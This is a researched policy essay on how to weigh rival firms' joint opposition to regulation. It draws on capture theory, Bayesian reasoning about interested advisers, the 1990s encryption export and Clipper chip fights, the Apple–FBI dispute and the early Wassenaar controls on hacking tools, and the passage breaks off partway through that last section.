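# When rival AI firms unite against regulation, and what their agreement tells us

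## Capture, public interest and what agreement among competitors can show

Competing companies sometimes take a joint public position on a government measure. Technology firms have repeatedly formed coalitions to do this, on encryption, on hacking software and research into software flaws, and since 2026 on AI models that find such flaws. They generally argue that the measure would harm the public, but it would usually cost them money too. Officials can seldom check the technical argument themselves, so they have to decide how much weight to give the rivals' agreement.

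In the 1990s Shell and Exxon competed for the same motorists, but both belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, a business group that fought the Kyoto protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Shell left in June 1998, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth credited its own campaigning. The economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), paired that claim with a remark by the chairman of Shell Transport and Trading that the company was promoting natural gas in countries with large coal reserves. A treaty that made carbon expensive would hurt coal most and probably help gas. Shell's departure could therefore be explained by public pressure, its gas business or both. The members' earlier agreement is just as hard to interpret, because they may have thought the treaty a bad one, but it also threatened what many of them sold.

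### What capture means

The modern idea of regulatory capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on it, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

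Stigler started from the state's power to compel, which no company has. An industry could ask the state for cash, but cash attracts newcomers who take a share of it, so an industry with influence prefers rules that keep newcomers out or hold back substitutes. By the early 1930s American railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds if the truck served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Damage to the roads can hardly explain that difference. But across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the railways ran longer hauls (and had less to fear from trucks), and also where the roads were better. The limits reflected both the railways' interest and public concern for the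 highways.

Regulatory capture is hard to prove. Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Another economist, Roger Noll, objected that every rule moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, endorse the objection and set a stricter test. By their definition, capture occurs when an industry's deliberate actions consistently or repeatedly steer regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Under their test, anyone alleging capture has to explain what the public interest is, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry pushed for the move effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

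A motive or a suggestive quotation is not enough to pass this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, since it would come round to the railways' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it records only a prediction, by a man who may have had an interest in the matter. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board is the nearest thing to an established case of capture in America. By Stigler's account, the board had not let in one new trunk airline since 1938. Even so, they find too little proof that the industry's efforts caused this result. They admit that such a high standard will leave some real capture undiagnosed.

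The term "public interest" in the definition is hard to pin down. Some people would measure it by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, others by adding up costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these measures, but they ask for an account definite enough for evidence or argument to overturn. One example is a rule on a security tool, which is software, hardware or an AI model that people use to protect systems or find their flaws, and that an attacker may also be able to use. A workable account would be that the rule serves the public if it leaves people's data and systems safer on balance than having no rule, counting both the attacks it prevents and the defensive work it hampers, and if people would accept the money and privacy they give up for it. This account meets the test because people can dispute every part of it and evidence can count against it.

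In the kind of capture Stigler described, an industry obtains rules that favor it. Industries also capture policy by blocking rules or weakening them until they no longer constrain anyone, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. One of their examples is preemption, in which a federal law or policy displaces state laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. The definition of capture has to cover both kinds because industry steers policy in each case, and a firm that cannot block a rule may settle for writing it.

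They suggest in their introduction that firms should find it easier to unite behind less regulation, which lowers costs for all of them, than behind new barriers to entry, which help some firms and hurt others. If so, a united industry front against a rule is roughly what we should expect whether the rule is good or bad. A united request for a rule is more surprising and deserves a closer look, though it may be partly because the firms that would lose are not in the coalition. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman points out that even rules that do some good can favor large firms. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller banks have disappeared since the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banking safer.

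Industry influence on a rule is not by itself a reason to scrap it. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly new one, from weak capture, where industry influence has made the rule worse for the public but it still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is nearly everywhere and strong capture much rarer. Their judgement comes from a volume of mostly American case studies, and it would be rash to rely on it for a new technology.

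### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Yandle went to work for the US government reviewing proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that many already knew it, and that some industry representatives worried he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this through the history of Sunday closing laws for bars and liquor stores. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers wanted them too, because the laws gave them the trade to themselves on Sundays. The Baptists supplied a public argument that the bootleggers could never have made, and the regulators got a law that was simple to enforce.

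Yandle's later essay adds the practical test of looking at a rule's details. A bootlegger gains from a ban on Sunday *sales* of alcohol but would be ruined by a ban on Sunday *drinking*, while a Baptist might welcome both. In 1977 Congress required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, as did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, who would otherwise have lost sales to cleaner western coal.

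The same pairing can form against a rule. A privacy campaigner and a phone maker may both oppose a limit on encryption, one to protect dissidents and the other to protect sales. The bootlegger's support makes the Baptist's argument neither stronger nor weaker. Sunday drinking may have been as harmful as the Baptists thought, but someone should check that without counting the bootlegger's support as evidence.

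### Why rivals seldom pay for each other's lobbying

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why some industries do not form a coalition against a shared threat. A tariff or the repeal of a law benefits every firm in the industry, including those that gave nothing to the campaign. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $1 million campaign would save an industry $10 million. If the industry has 1,000 equal firms, each stands to save $10,000, so none will fund the campaign alone, and one firm's contribution makes no visible difference to the outcome. Each firm therefore leaves it to the others. If there are five equal firms, each stands to save $2 million, and any one of them would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole campaign.

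Olson concluded that small groups of large companies organise, while large groups mostly do not unless members get something else, such as useful trade statistics, or have to join. As evidence, he cited the American metal products industry, where 153 of 421 trade associations had fewer than 20 members. Even associations that look broad can depend on a few members for much of their money. About 5 per cent of the National Association of Manufacturers' members contributed about half its funds, which Olson called a tendency for the small to exploit the great. He would expect lobbying in markets with a handful of large suppliers, such as those for phone operating systems and the most capable AI models.

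He also explained how the same companies can be both enemies and allies. In the market, a firm wants fewer competitors because any sale a rival makes at the going price is one the firm loses. When firms seek lower taxes or some other change in policy, one firm's benefit takes nothing from another's, so each wants as much help as it can get. Rivalry over customers is therefore very weak evidence that two companies disagree in front of a regulator.

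Signing an open letter costs a company almost nothing. Olson's argument implies that a company that spends substantial money on a campaign, when it could have relied on others' efforts, probably has an unusually large stake in the outcome or cares about it for reasons other than profit. A list of signatories is not enough to show which explanation applies.

### What a biased adviser's word is worth

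Regulators cannot simply ignore interested parties, because the company that built a system usually knows best what a new rule would break. *Seeking Truth for Power*, by Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, opens with a 1950 Supreme Court line about getting information from "those who best can give it" and who would most like to withhold it.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; journal version 1986) examines when such advice can be trusted, assuming that advisers can hide facts but that the facts they present are verifiable. A shrewd regulator who knows what an adviser wants and what kind of evidence it should have may need only one adviser. If a company claims that compliance would be ruinous but withholds its cost figures, the regulator assumes the costs are low, so any company with higher costs has reason to show them. A regulator without that knowledge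 needs competition among advisers, and even that is not generally enough. Competition helps most when the advisers' interests conflict sharply. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's later restatement of the central result, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) drops the assumption that anyone can verify the advice. A decision maker consults two experts in turn, both of whom know more than she does and want something slightly different from what she wants. If the two lean the same way, consulting both is never better than consulting one. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and with a chance for rebuttal they may reveal the whole truth. In both papers, the result depends on how the advisers' interests compare on the question at hand. Two cloud companies that compete for every contract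 may still lean the same way on a rule that would cost them both money.

Some made-up numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a proposed rule is harmful or harmless. Bayes' rule gives the way to update on what anyone does:

new odds of harm = old odds × (chance of that conduct if the rule is harmful ÷ chance of it if the rule is harmless)

If the rule would cost a firm money, the firm opposes it 95% of the time when the rule is harmful and 90% of the time when it is not. For a party with no stake, the figures are 90% and 20%.

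| What the regulator sees | Chance if harmful | Chance if harmless | Resulting probability that the rule is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One affected firm opposes | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Ten affected firms oppose, each judging separately | 60% | 35% | 63% |
| One party with no stake opposes | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| One affected firm declines to oppose | 5% | 10% | 33% |

The ten-firm row overstates the evidence from the firms' agreement because it assumes that each company decided independently. Even on that assumption, it would take 28 such companies to provide as much evidence as one party with no stake. Firms that face the same cost, and are often advised by the same trade association, do not decide independently. Once the first has objected, the others are nearly certain to follow, so their objections add almost no evidence and the figure stays close to 51%.

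As the last row shows, a regulator learns more when a firm that would lose money from a rule declines to fight it than when the firm opposes it, because silence was so unlikely. Lawyers call a position that harms the party taking it a statement against interest, and the arithmetic shows why it is better evidence than a position that benefits the party. The size of the stake also matters. If the firm would oppose a harmless rule only half the time, say because compliance is cheap, its opposition moves the probability to about 66%.

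The points above concern only the fact that someone objects. If an affected firm also brings a test result or a working demonstration that anyone can repeat, that evidence is worth the same whoever brings it.

### Six questions for a coalition

Political scientists have counted how often lobbying coalitions win, but winning doesn't show that a coalition is right. To help judge whether it is, an outsider can ask any coalition of competitors six questions.

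1. **Who gains and who loses?** The answer has to include the details of a rule, such as its thresholds and exemptions. Large firms may accept a burden that weighs more heavily on small ones.

2. **Do people without a stake agree?** In the example one such voice outweighed ten affected firms. An academic whose laboratory depends on the firms' money belongs somewhere in between.

3. **Could outsiders check the factual claims, and did the claims hold?** A claim that a rule would make a routine security task illegal can be compared with the text. A forecast of ruin can only wait for events, or for the rule's defeat, after which nobody finds out.

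4. **Did the coalition offer an alternative?** A group that accepts the aim and objects to the means can usually name another way of reaching the aim. The proposal then needs the same scrutiny as the original, since offering one is also how an industry shapes a rule to suit itself.

5. **Did members pay a cost?** Lost contracts, legal risk and money spent where a firm could have ridden free all count for more than a signature. So does support for a rule that would bind the signatory harder than its rivals.

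6. **Who stayed out?** A company with the same stake that refuses to join, or leaves as Shell did, may have seen a weakness in the case. It may also have a different business to protect, and the way to find out is to ask the first question again, about that company.

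## The fights over encryption, from the Clipper chip to Apple's phones

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Engineers measure keys in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Companies, dissidents and kidnappers can all use the same encryption, so police and intelligence agencies have tried for decades to keep a way to read encrypted information. American technology companies have united against these efforts twice. Between 1993 and 2000 they fought limits on the encryption they could sell, and since 2014 they have fought demands to help the police read their customers' encrypted data.

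### How the Clipper chip worked

In the early 1990s Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country, but the government classed it as a munition, so manufacturers needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. In 1992 AT&T announced a box that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls. According to the cryptographer Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), officials feared that criminals would use the box to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed a replacement for the box's encryption. AT&T agreed to switch and recalled the original model. In return the government promised to buy a large number of the new boxes, which sold for over $1,000 each.

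In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip and offered it to the whole industry. Manufacturers who used it could export strong encryption freely, but they had to accept key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of encryption keys for the authorities to use.

Every Clipper chip left the factory with its own serial number and secret "unit key". The government split each unit key in two. EPIC, a privacy group, records that the attorney general named the Treasury and the federal standards agency, NIST, to hold the halves. Neither agency could work out the key from its own half. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a new 80-bit session key, which the chips used to encrypt the conversation with a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. Each device also had to send a 128-bit "law enforcement access field", because the chip at the other end would decrypt nothing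 until it had received a valid one. The field held the sender's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the sender's unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short number computed from other data that let the receiving chip detect tampering. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.

Police with a wiretap would record the call and the field, open the field with the family key and read the chip's serial number. They would ask the two agencies for their halves of that chip's unit key. Together, the halves unlocked the session key, which unlocked the call without anyone having to break Skipjack.

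The government kept Skipjack secret because anyone who knew it might build compatible devices that left out the access field. Barlow (1993), a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quotes the government's reviewers saying so. According to NIST, the outside cryptographers who examined the cipher found no significant risk of a hidden way in, but most cryptographers could not check for themselves. Clipper was also voluntary, and Barlow asked why any competent criminal would choose it. Officials hoped bulk government orders would make it the usual choice, and careless criminals would then presumably use it too. Barlow feared that the government would ban other encryption once enough people had Clipper.

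### Blaze's forged fields

Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested whether the hardware forced people to send the access field. The NSA gave him a prototype computer card that used a chip closely related to Clipper, and agreed to let him publish his findings. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), he described two ways round the safeguard.

One way around the Clipper chip's government access needed the sender and receiver to cooperate. The chip required a valid access field but could not check where it came from. The sender could therefore leave the field out, and the receiver could have his own card generate one and feed it back in.

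The other way let a cheater talk to an honest user. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so the checksum was the only part of the field it could test. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so about one in 65,536 random fields would pass. Blaze's card took 38 milliseconds to test each guess, so finding a forgery that worked took about 42 minutes on average. Sixty cards could do it in under 45 seconds. The honest user's chip would accept the forged field, but police who opened it would find only random numbers.

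Forty-two minutes is far too long to wait at the start of a phone call, and the police mostly wanted to listen to phone calls. The delay matters much less for email or stored files, and Blaze built a working file-storage program that exploited the flaw. NIST (1994) replied that the "basic design objective" had been met, which was a fair point about telephones but not about computers. Designers could also have repaired the flaw with a checksum of 32 or 64 bits, though they would have had to re-engineer many of the chips and the software around them. The flaw therefore counts against this design much more than against escrow in general.

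Blaze's test is still unusually good evidence because he worked for AT&T, whose product he was criticising, and anybody with a card could repeat it. Some AT&T executives could not see why anyone would publish such a result, though his managers at the laboratory defended him. By 2011 Blaze thought that escrow would have failed even with a sound checksum, because the store of keys would have tempted every spy and the scheme required a special chip for something that software could do for almost nothing. Only AT&T ever made a full product around the chip.

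### Forty bits

Export licences were the government's main leverage. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes a 1992 deal in which the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on fast approval for products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A personal computer of the time could try every 40-bit key in about a month. The government's own civilian standard, DES, used 56-bit keys, which made it 65,536 times harder to crack. For the public-key encryption that two computers use to set up a connection, the rules capped keys at 512 bits, a limit that became important again much later.

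Even so, the intelligence agencies were unhappy with 40-bit keys. An interceptor has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, and it cannot sort messages that quickly if everyone encrypts them, even weakly.

The export limit did not legally restrict what Americans could use at home, but a committee found in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that it weakened the encryption they used. Vendors made about half their sales abroad and did not want to build, market and support two versions of everything. Netscape sold a strong version of its web browser in North American shops and let anyone download a weak one, and most Americans downloaded the weak one. Microsoft shipped one edition of Windows NT worldwide, with 40-bit encryption as standard. The FBI told the committee that export controls may well have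 slowed the sale of encryption inside the United States. The FBI wanted such controls, so it had little reason to volunteer this unless it saw the effect as a benefit.

Industry groups' estimates of the damage varied widely. The Software Publishers Association cited $160 million of known losses in 1993. The Business Software Alliance estimated that $6–9 billion of revenue was at risk. A group of large computer makers forecast that by 2000 the yearly exposure would reach $3–6 billion on encryption products and another $30–60 billion on the computer systems sold with them. *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) reported an estimate of up to $96 billion over five years.

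The National Research Council committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Customers who buy a French word processor seldom explain why, and if the product includes encryption, one can count the value of the encryption alone or of the whole word processor. The committee concluded that such estimates could not decide policy, although it thought even the lowest, a few hundred million dollars a year, was not trivial. It was more impressed by problems that vendors could document: licences refused without reasons, no independent appeal, and small firms leaving out encryption because they had no lawyers to deal with the rules.

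### Coalitions for and against the government

The Digital Privacy and Security Working Group, which EFF chaired, ran the first joint campaign. The group was almost a decade old when Clipper appeared. The signers of its May 1993 letter to President Clinton included Apple, AT&T, IBM, Microsoft and RSA, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) (Digital Privacy and Security Working Group, 1993). The group sent the White House 118 questions, including who would hold the keys and why a foreigner would buy a phone that the American government could listen to. Barlow thought the White House answered few of them. He also noticed that AT&T, a member of the group, had been the first company to commit to Clipper.

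In December the group wrote again, in a letter that McCandlish (1993) circulated for EFF in *DPSWG Crypto-Policy Statement to White House*. The signers gave "tentative acceptance" to Clipper on condition that it stayed a voluntary alternative to ordinary encryption. They also asked the administration to relax export controls, calling this a key test of whether the choice was really voluntary. McCandlish denied that this was a deal.

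Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which had signed in May, objected to the December letter. Its staff wrote to Clinton that the companies were ready to endorse Clipper "in exchange for new opportunities to market products", which they called perhaps a good deal for the members but a terrible one for the country (Sobel, 1993, *CPSR Letter to Clinton*). The following month CPSR (1994) organised a letter from more than three dozen cryptographers and other experts calling for Clipper to be abandoned. CPSR's criticism doesn't fully explain the December letter, because the ACLU and EFF had also signed it and had no products to sell. But the companies' objection had moved from the chip to the conditions of trade, as one would expect of firms protecting exports.

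The administration adopted Clipper as a federal standard in February 1994, but few people bought it. In 1995 the administration proposed easier exports for software with 64-bit keys, provided the keys were "properly escrowed". In October 1996 it made a more tempting offer, allowing companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery". This was a broader form of escrow that gave an authorised party some way to get the key, not necessarily by holding a copy. EPIC notes that a day after the announcement, an IBM-led group of companies said it would develop the technology.

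Business Wire's *High-Tech Leaders Join Forces to Enable International Strong Encryption* (1996) lists eleven founders of the Key Recovery Alliance, including Apple, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, RSA and Sun. The founders said they hoped their work would lead governments to ease export restrictions. Apple's chief technology officer said the company "recognizes and supports the need for key recovery". RSA's president was less enthusiastic and called export controls "a fact of life". By December, 29 more members had joined, according to *KRA_gak* (1996), a summary of the alliance's own announcement.

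The alliance shows that several companies would tolerate police access if it let them sell abroad. It shows less about what they thought of the security risk, since any company that refused the terms could lose foreign customers to rivals that accepted them. Other parts of the industry resisted. A group of trade associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the administration that key recovery was expensive and had little or no market.

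In March 1998 the industry launched Americans for Computer Privacy to fight limits on encryption. Citizens for Sound Economy's *CSE Joins Coalition on Encryption* counted nearly 100 companies, associations and non-profit groups at the launch, and InternetNews' *Ad Campaign Launched To Fight Encryption Limits* named Microsoft, Intel and Sun among the members. Sun had thus been on both sides of the argument within eighteen months. In a letter reproduced in EFF's *Civil Liberties Community Welcomes* (1998), the ACLU, EFF and EPIC welcomed the coalition as "an important ally" and asked for complete repeal of the export controls and resistance to any domestic limits.

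### The independent study and the retreat

The National Research Council's study was the best outside check on both sides. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearance, and those thirteen concluded that the main questions could be settled without classified information. This undercut officials' frequent argument that critics would agree with them if they could see the secrets.

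The committee accepted the police's argument that without access to criminals' messages and files "some criminal investigations and prosecutions will be significantly impaired". But it judged that wide use of encryption would do more good than harm, partly because encryption prevents crimes such as the theft of trade secrets. It opposed any ban on encryption at home and said the government should not push escrow aggressively, since no one had run such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve the police's worst problems. It suggested that the government try escrow within government first and spend money on new investigative techniques.

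The committee gave the companies only part of what they wanted on exports. It proposed free export of 56-bit DES, but stronger products could go only to approved firms willing to hand over decrypted information on a lawful request. Controls would loosen gradually but not disappear, giving the NSA time to adapt.

The government eventually went further than that. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* traces the steps. In 1998 officials allowed 56-bit exports without any promise of key recovery. In September 1999 they announced that companies could export keys of any length to almost any private customer after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. The detailed rules followed in January 2000. Diffie and Landau, who both worked for Sun, reported that the industry saw them as a victory. (Governments would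 try export controls again in 2013, on hacking software.)

Blaze later looked for the damage that the police had predicted. Federal and state authorities reported 3,194 wiretaps in 2010. They encountered encryption in six, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Blaze thought investigators had adapted by collecting messages before encryption or after decryption, for instance on a suspect's own computer. These figures cover only live wiretaps, not locked phones in police custody, which were about to become the main complaint.

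### What the old rules left behind

After the export controls ended, no one could check the vendors' forecasts of billions in losses. Their other claim, that deliberately weak encryption would also endanger Americans, was not tested until fifteen years later.

In the 1990s engineers built weak export options into the protocol that secures web traffic, so that American servers could talk to foreign browsers. After 2000 nobody needed the options, but many servers still offered them. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website changed the browser's opening request to one for export-grade security. The server replied with a 512-bit key, and browsers with a certain bug, including Apple's and Google's, accepted it although they had not requested it. Researchers broke such a key in less than eight hours with about $100 of rented computing.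 Since many servers used the same weak key for long periods, breaking it once could expose a lot of traffic.

In May another team published Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing keys. After a week of preparatory calculations for one widely shared 512-bit number, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

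Both attacks resulted directly from the 512-bit cap. They support the warning that a rule aimed at foreigners would weaken everyone's security, and they show that the harm can outlast the rule. The industry is partly to blame, since it had fifteen years to delete the old code. Companies in the 1990s had also talked much more about lost sales than about this danger. The National Research Council gave the most careful explanation of how weak foreign versions led to weak domestic ones.

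### The locked iPhone

In September 2014 Apple released phone software that encrypted most of a phone's contents with a key derived partly from the owner's passcode. Apple had previously extracted data from locked phones for investigators with warrants, but said it could no longer do so. Google announced similar plans for Android. The FBI director, James Comey, warned that investigators were "going dark".

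On 2 December 2015 a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a gunfight with the police. The FBI recovered an iPhone that the county, the husband's employer, had issued to him, but could not risk guessing the passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off the erasure and the delays between guesses, so that a computer could try every combination. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions.

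Apple refused, arguing that software written for one phone would work on others, that governments everywhere would ask for it, and that Congress had never given courts the power to order such help. The Justice Department answered that it wanted help with a single phone, and that Apple was protecting its business model and marketing. Other prosecutors soon made the single-phone claim hard to believe. Apple was already contesting similar requests elsewhere, and the Manhattan district attorney said he would want his own backlog of phones opened too. At the end of February, a judge ruled for Apple in one of those other cases, a drug prosecution in Brooklyn.

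Apple's rivals then backed it with amicus briefs, which are filings by people who are not parties to a case but want to inform the court. Google and Microsoft, which made competing phone software, filed one with Amazon, Facebook and others. Twitter, eBay, LinkedIn and others filed another, and AT&T and Intel each filed their own. Civil liberties groups and independent security experts also supported Apple, while police organisations and some of the victims' families supported the government.

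No court considered these briefs on appeal. The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay, and a week later it withdrew because it had opened the phone with an outside supplier's tool. In March 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on whether the FBI had tried its own options before turning to Apple. He found that Comey and others had not lied when they said the bureau needed Apple, but that the unit responsible had not asked everyone who might help. The head of another FBI unit knew a contractor who was about 90 per cent of the way to a solution, but began asking for help only shortly before the government went to court. One official suspected that colleagues had not looked hard for a solution because they wanted the legal precedent.

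### London and Brussels

Britain tried a quieter method. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers require a company to maintain the ability to hand over data, through a notice the company may not disclose. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one the previous month. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts customers' online backups so that even Apple cannot read them, and it reportedly covered users worldwide.

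Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain. It also appealed to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance, which in April refused the government's request to keep even the bare facts of the case secret. WhatsApp, a competitor in messaging, asked to intervene on Apple's side. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had backed down, but by October newspapers had reported a new notice, limited to British users.

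In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for child abuse images and for adults grooming children. Opponents called the plan "chat control". A service with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, could comply only by inspecting messages on the user's own phone, before encryption or after decryption. The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states argued for two more years before agreeing, in November 2025, on a position that would allow services to scan messages but not require it. They then began negotiations with the Parliament.

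### The police case and the engineers' answer

Police and prosecutors have a strong argument. Judges have long been able to authorise a search of any house, safe or filing cabinet. A phone may hold the only record of a murder, and if no key exists, a warrant to search it is useless. In the first year after Apple's change, the Manhattan district attorney's office could not carry out about 111 search warrants for phones, in cases that included homicide and the sexual abuse of children. This limit on searches resulted from a product decision by two companies, and nobody had voted for it.

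The figures on child abuse are larger. Facebook made nearly 17 million reports of suspected abuse material in 2018, mostly by scanning messages. When the company planned to encrypt those messages, the American clearing house for such reports estimated that about 70 per cent of the reports would disappear. Some of them lead to a child who is still being abused. Victims whom nobody finds do not appear in the statistics, so a low count of failed investigations does not prove that the harm is small. But official counts have also overstated the problem. In 2018 the FBI admitted that a programming error had badly inflated its figure of nearly 7,800 phones it could not open in a year.

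In July 2015 fifteen cryptographers and security engineers, including Blaze, Diffie and Landau, published *Keys Under Doormats*, which made three technical objections to guaranteed access for the authorities. First, modern systems create a new key for each conversation and then destroy it, so that someone who breaks in later cannot read earlier messages. Guaranteed access would mean keeping those keys or something equivalent. Second, it would make systems more complex and therefore more prone to flaws, as Clipper's checksum had shown. Third, it would create a store of master credentials that hostile intelligence services would try to steal. The paper added that a company that gives one government access will struggle to refuse the next.

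Later events have supported them, especially about the store of credentials. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had got deep into American telephone companies, reportedly including the systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. That December a senior federal cybersecurity official advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, even though the government had spent years complaining about encryption.

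The engineers' argument is weaker for a locked phone that the police already hold. Ray Ozzie, who had testified for the software industry against export controls in 1993, proposed in 2018 that each phone store its passcode encrypted with a manufacturer's key. Police with the phone and a warrant could ask the manufacturer to decrypt the passcode. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently freeze it, so its owner would know. Nobody could use this for mass surveillance. Ozzie pointed out that manufacturers already guard a valuable key, the one that approves software updates. Critics replied that companies use the update key rarely and under tight control, while thousands of police requests a year would require many more people to handle the passcode key, with many more chances to steal it or trick someone. Engineers cannot settle this dispute alone, because it is about how much risk to accept.

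Scanning raises a different problem because it examines everybody's messages. In a hypothetical service that carries 10 billion messages a day, a scanner that errs on one in 100,000 would wrongly flag 100,000 messages daily. Matching known images can be much more accurate, but recognising new images or grooming in conversation is far harder. Several hundred scientists signed open letters against the European proposal on these grounds.

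The evidence indicates that guaranteed access to messages in transit would probably make most people less safe, as would scanning everyone's conversations for new material. Whether access to phones that police have already seized would do the same remains an open question.

### Sales in the first fight, brand in the second

Companies in the 1990s opposed weak encryption to protect their foreign sales, which also served the public by giving users better protection. RSA, a member of the coalition, even benefited from the 40-bit rule, because the two ciphers with automatic approval were its trade secrets and vendors who wanted that route had to license them. In 2016, Apple estimated that the FBI's software would take six to ten engineers up to a month. Its heavily advertised reputation for privacy was worth far more than that, and its rivals could expect to receive the next order. The companies'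 success in both fights hurt investigators and some victims of crime, who had nothing to sell and were not in the coalition.

People with no commercial stake agreed with the companies more fully in the Clipper chip fight than in the one over Apple's phones. Cryptographers, civil liberties groups and the National Research Council all opposed an aggressive push for key escrow, though the council's committee wanted to keep some export controls. In the Apple fight, most independent security specialists sided with the company, but many child protection groups, which also had no commercial stake, did not. The specialists' agreement is good evidence that guaranteed access to encrypted data is dangerous, but much weaker evidence about how to weigh that danger against harm to abused children.

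Outsiders could check the technical claims and mostly found them sound, but even a well-staffed committee could not verify the claims about money. Apple's forecast that more requests would follow came true almost at once. Its warning that the special software would escape was never tested, because Apple never wrote the software. The government's claim that only Apple could help proved wrong within six weeks.

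In the 1990s, companies offered voluntary Clipper and then key recovery as alternatives, and both times asked for easier exports. More surprisingly, Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them. Security researchers and the head of WhatsApp objected. Apple paused the plan within a month and later dropped it. It had tried to meet the police's aim by other means, but supporters of the European law could now say that the leading privacy brand had once thought scanning workable.

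An amicus brief costs a large company very little, so the rivals' support for Apple in 2016 is weak evidence of their sincerity. Apple risked more, since a Pew poll that February found that 51 per cent of Americans thought it should unlock the phone and 38 per cent thought it should not. In Britain it gave up a feature rather than weaken it secretly. But it gave way in China, where in 2018 it moved customers' online data, and the keys to it, to a local operator with state backing, as the law required. A company that resists only where it can bear the consequences may still be right about the technology, but its resistance is weaker evidence that it puts privacy first.

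The absences are informative in both cases. AT&T and RSA signed the working group's letter of May 1993 but not the one in December. AT&T had government orders for Clipper phones to protect. RSA's reason is less clear, but it might have disliked accepting Clipper even on conditions. In 2016 the phone maker BlackBerry stayed out of the briefs, and its chief executive had already criticised Apple for refusing lawful requests. BlackBerry sold many of its phones to governments, so its position matched its customers' interests about as closely as Apple's did.

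## Export controls on hacking tools, 2013–2021

Thirteen years after the United States dropped most limits on selling encryption abroad, it agreed with 40 other governments to license exports of hacking tools. This time human rights campaigners wanted an export control. Files from governments that fell in the Arab revolutions of 2011 had shown that Western companies were helping them spy on their citizens. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2015), which the computer scientist Collin Anderson wrote with five campaign groups, lists some of the evidence. A British firm had offered Egypt FinFisher, spyware that secretly takes over a target's computer. A French judicial inquiry was investigating whether the company Amesys, which had allegedly sold surveillance systems to Libya, was complicit in torture there.

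### What the governments agreed

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996. Its members keep common lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and revise the lists by consensus every December. Each government then writes the lists into its own law and decides which exports to license. As Maurer (2016) notes, no member can veto another's exports. A listed item can still be sold abroad, but the seller must first apply for a licence.

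In December 2013 the members added two kinds of surveillance product at the urging of Britain and France. One was equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale. The entry covered only products that performed every function on a list, and few people later complained about it.

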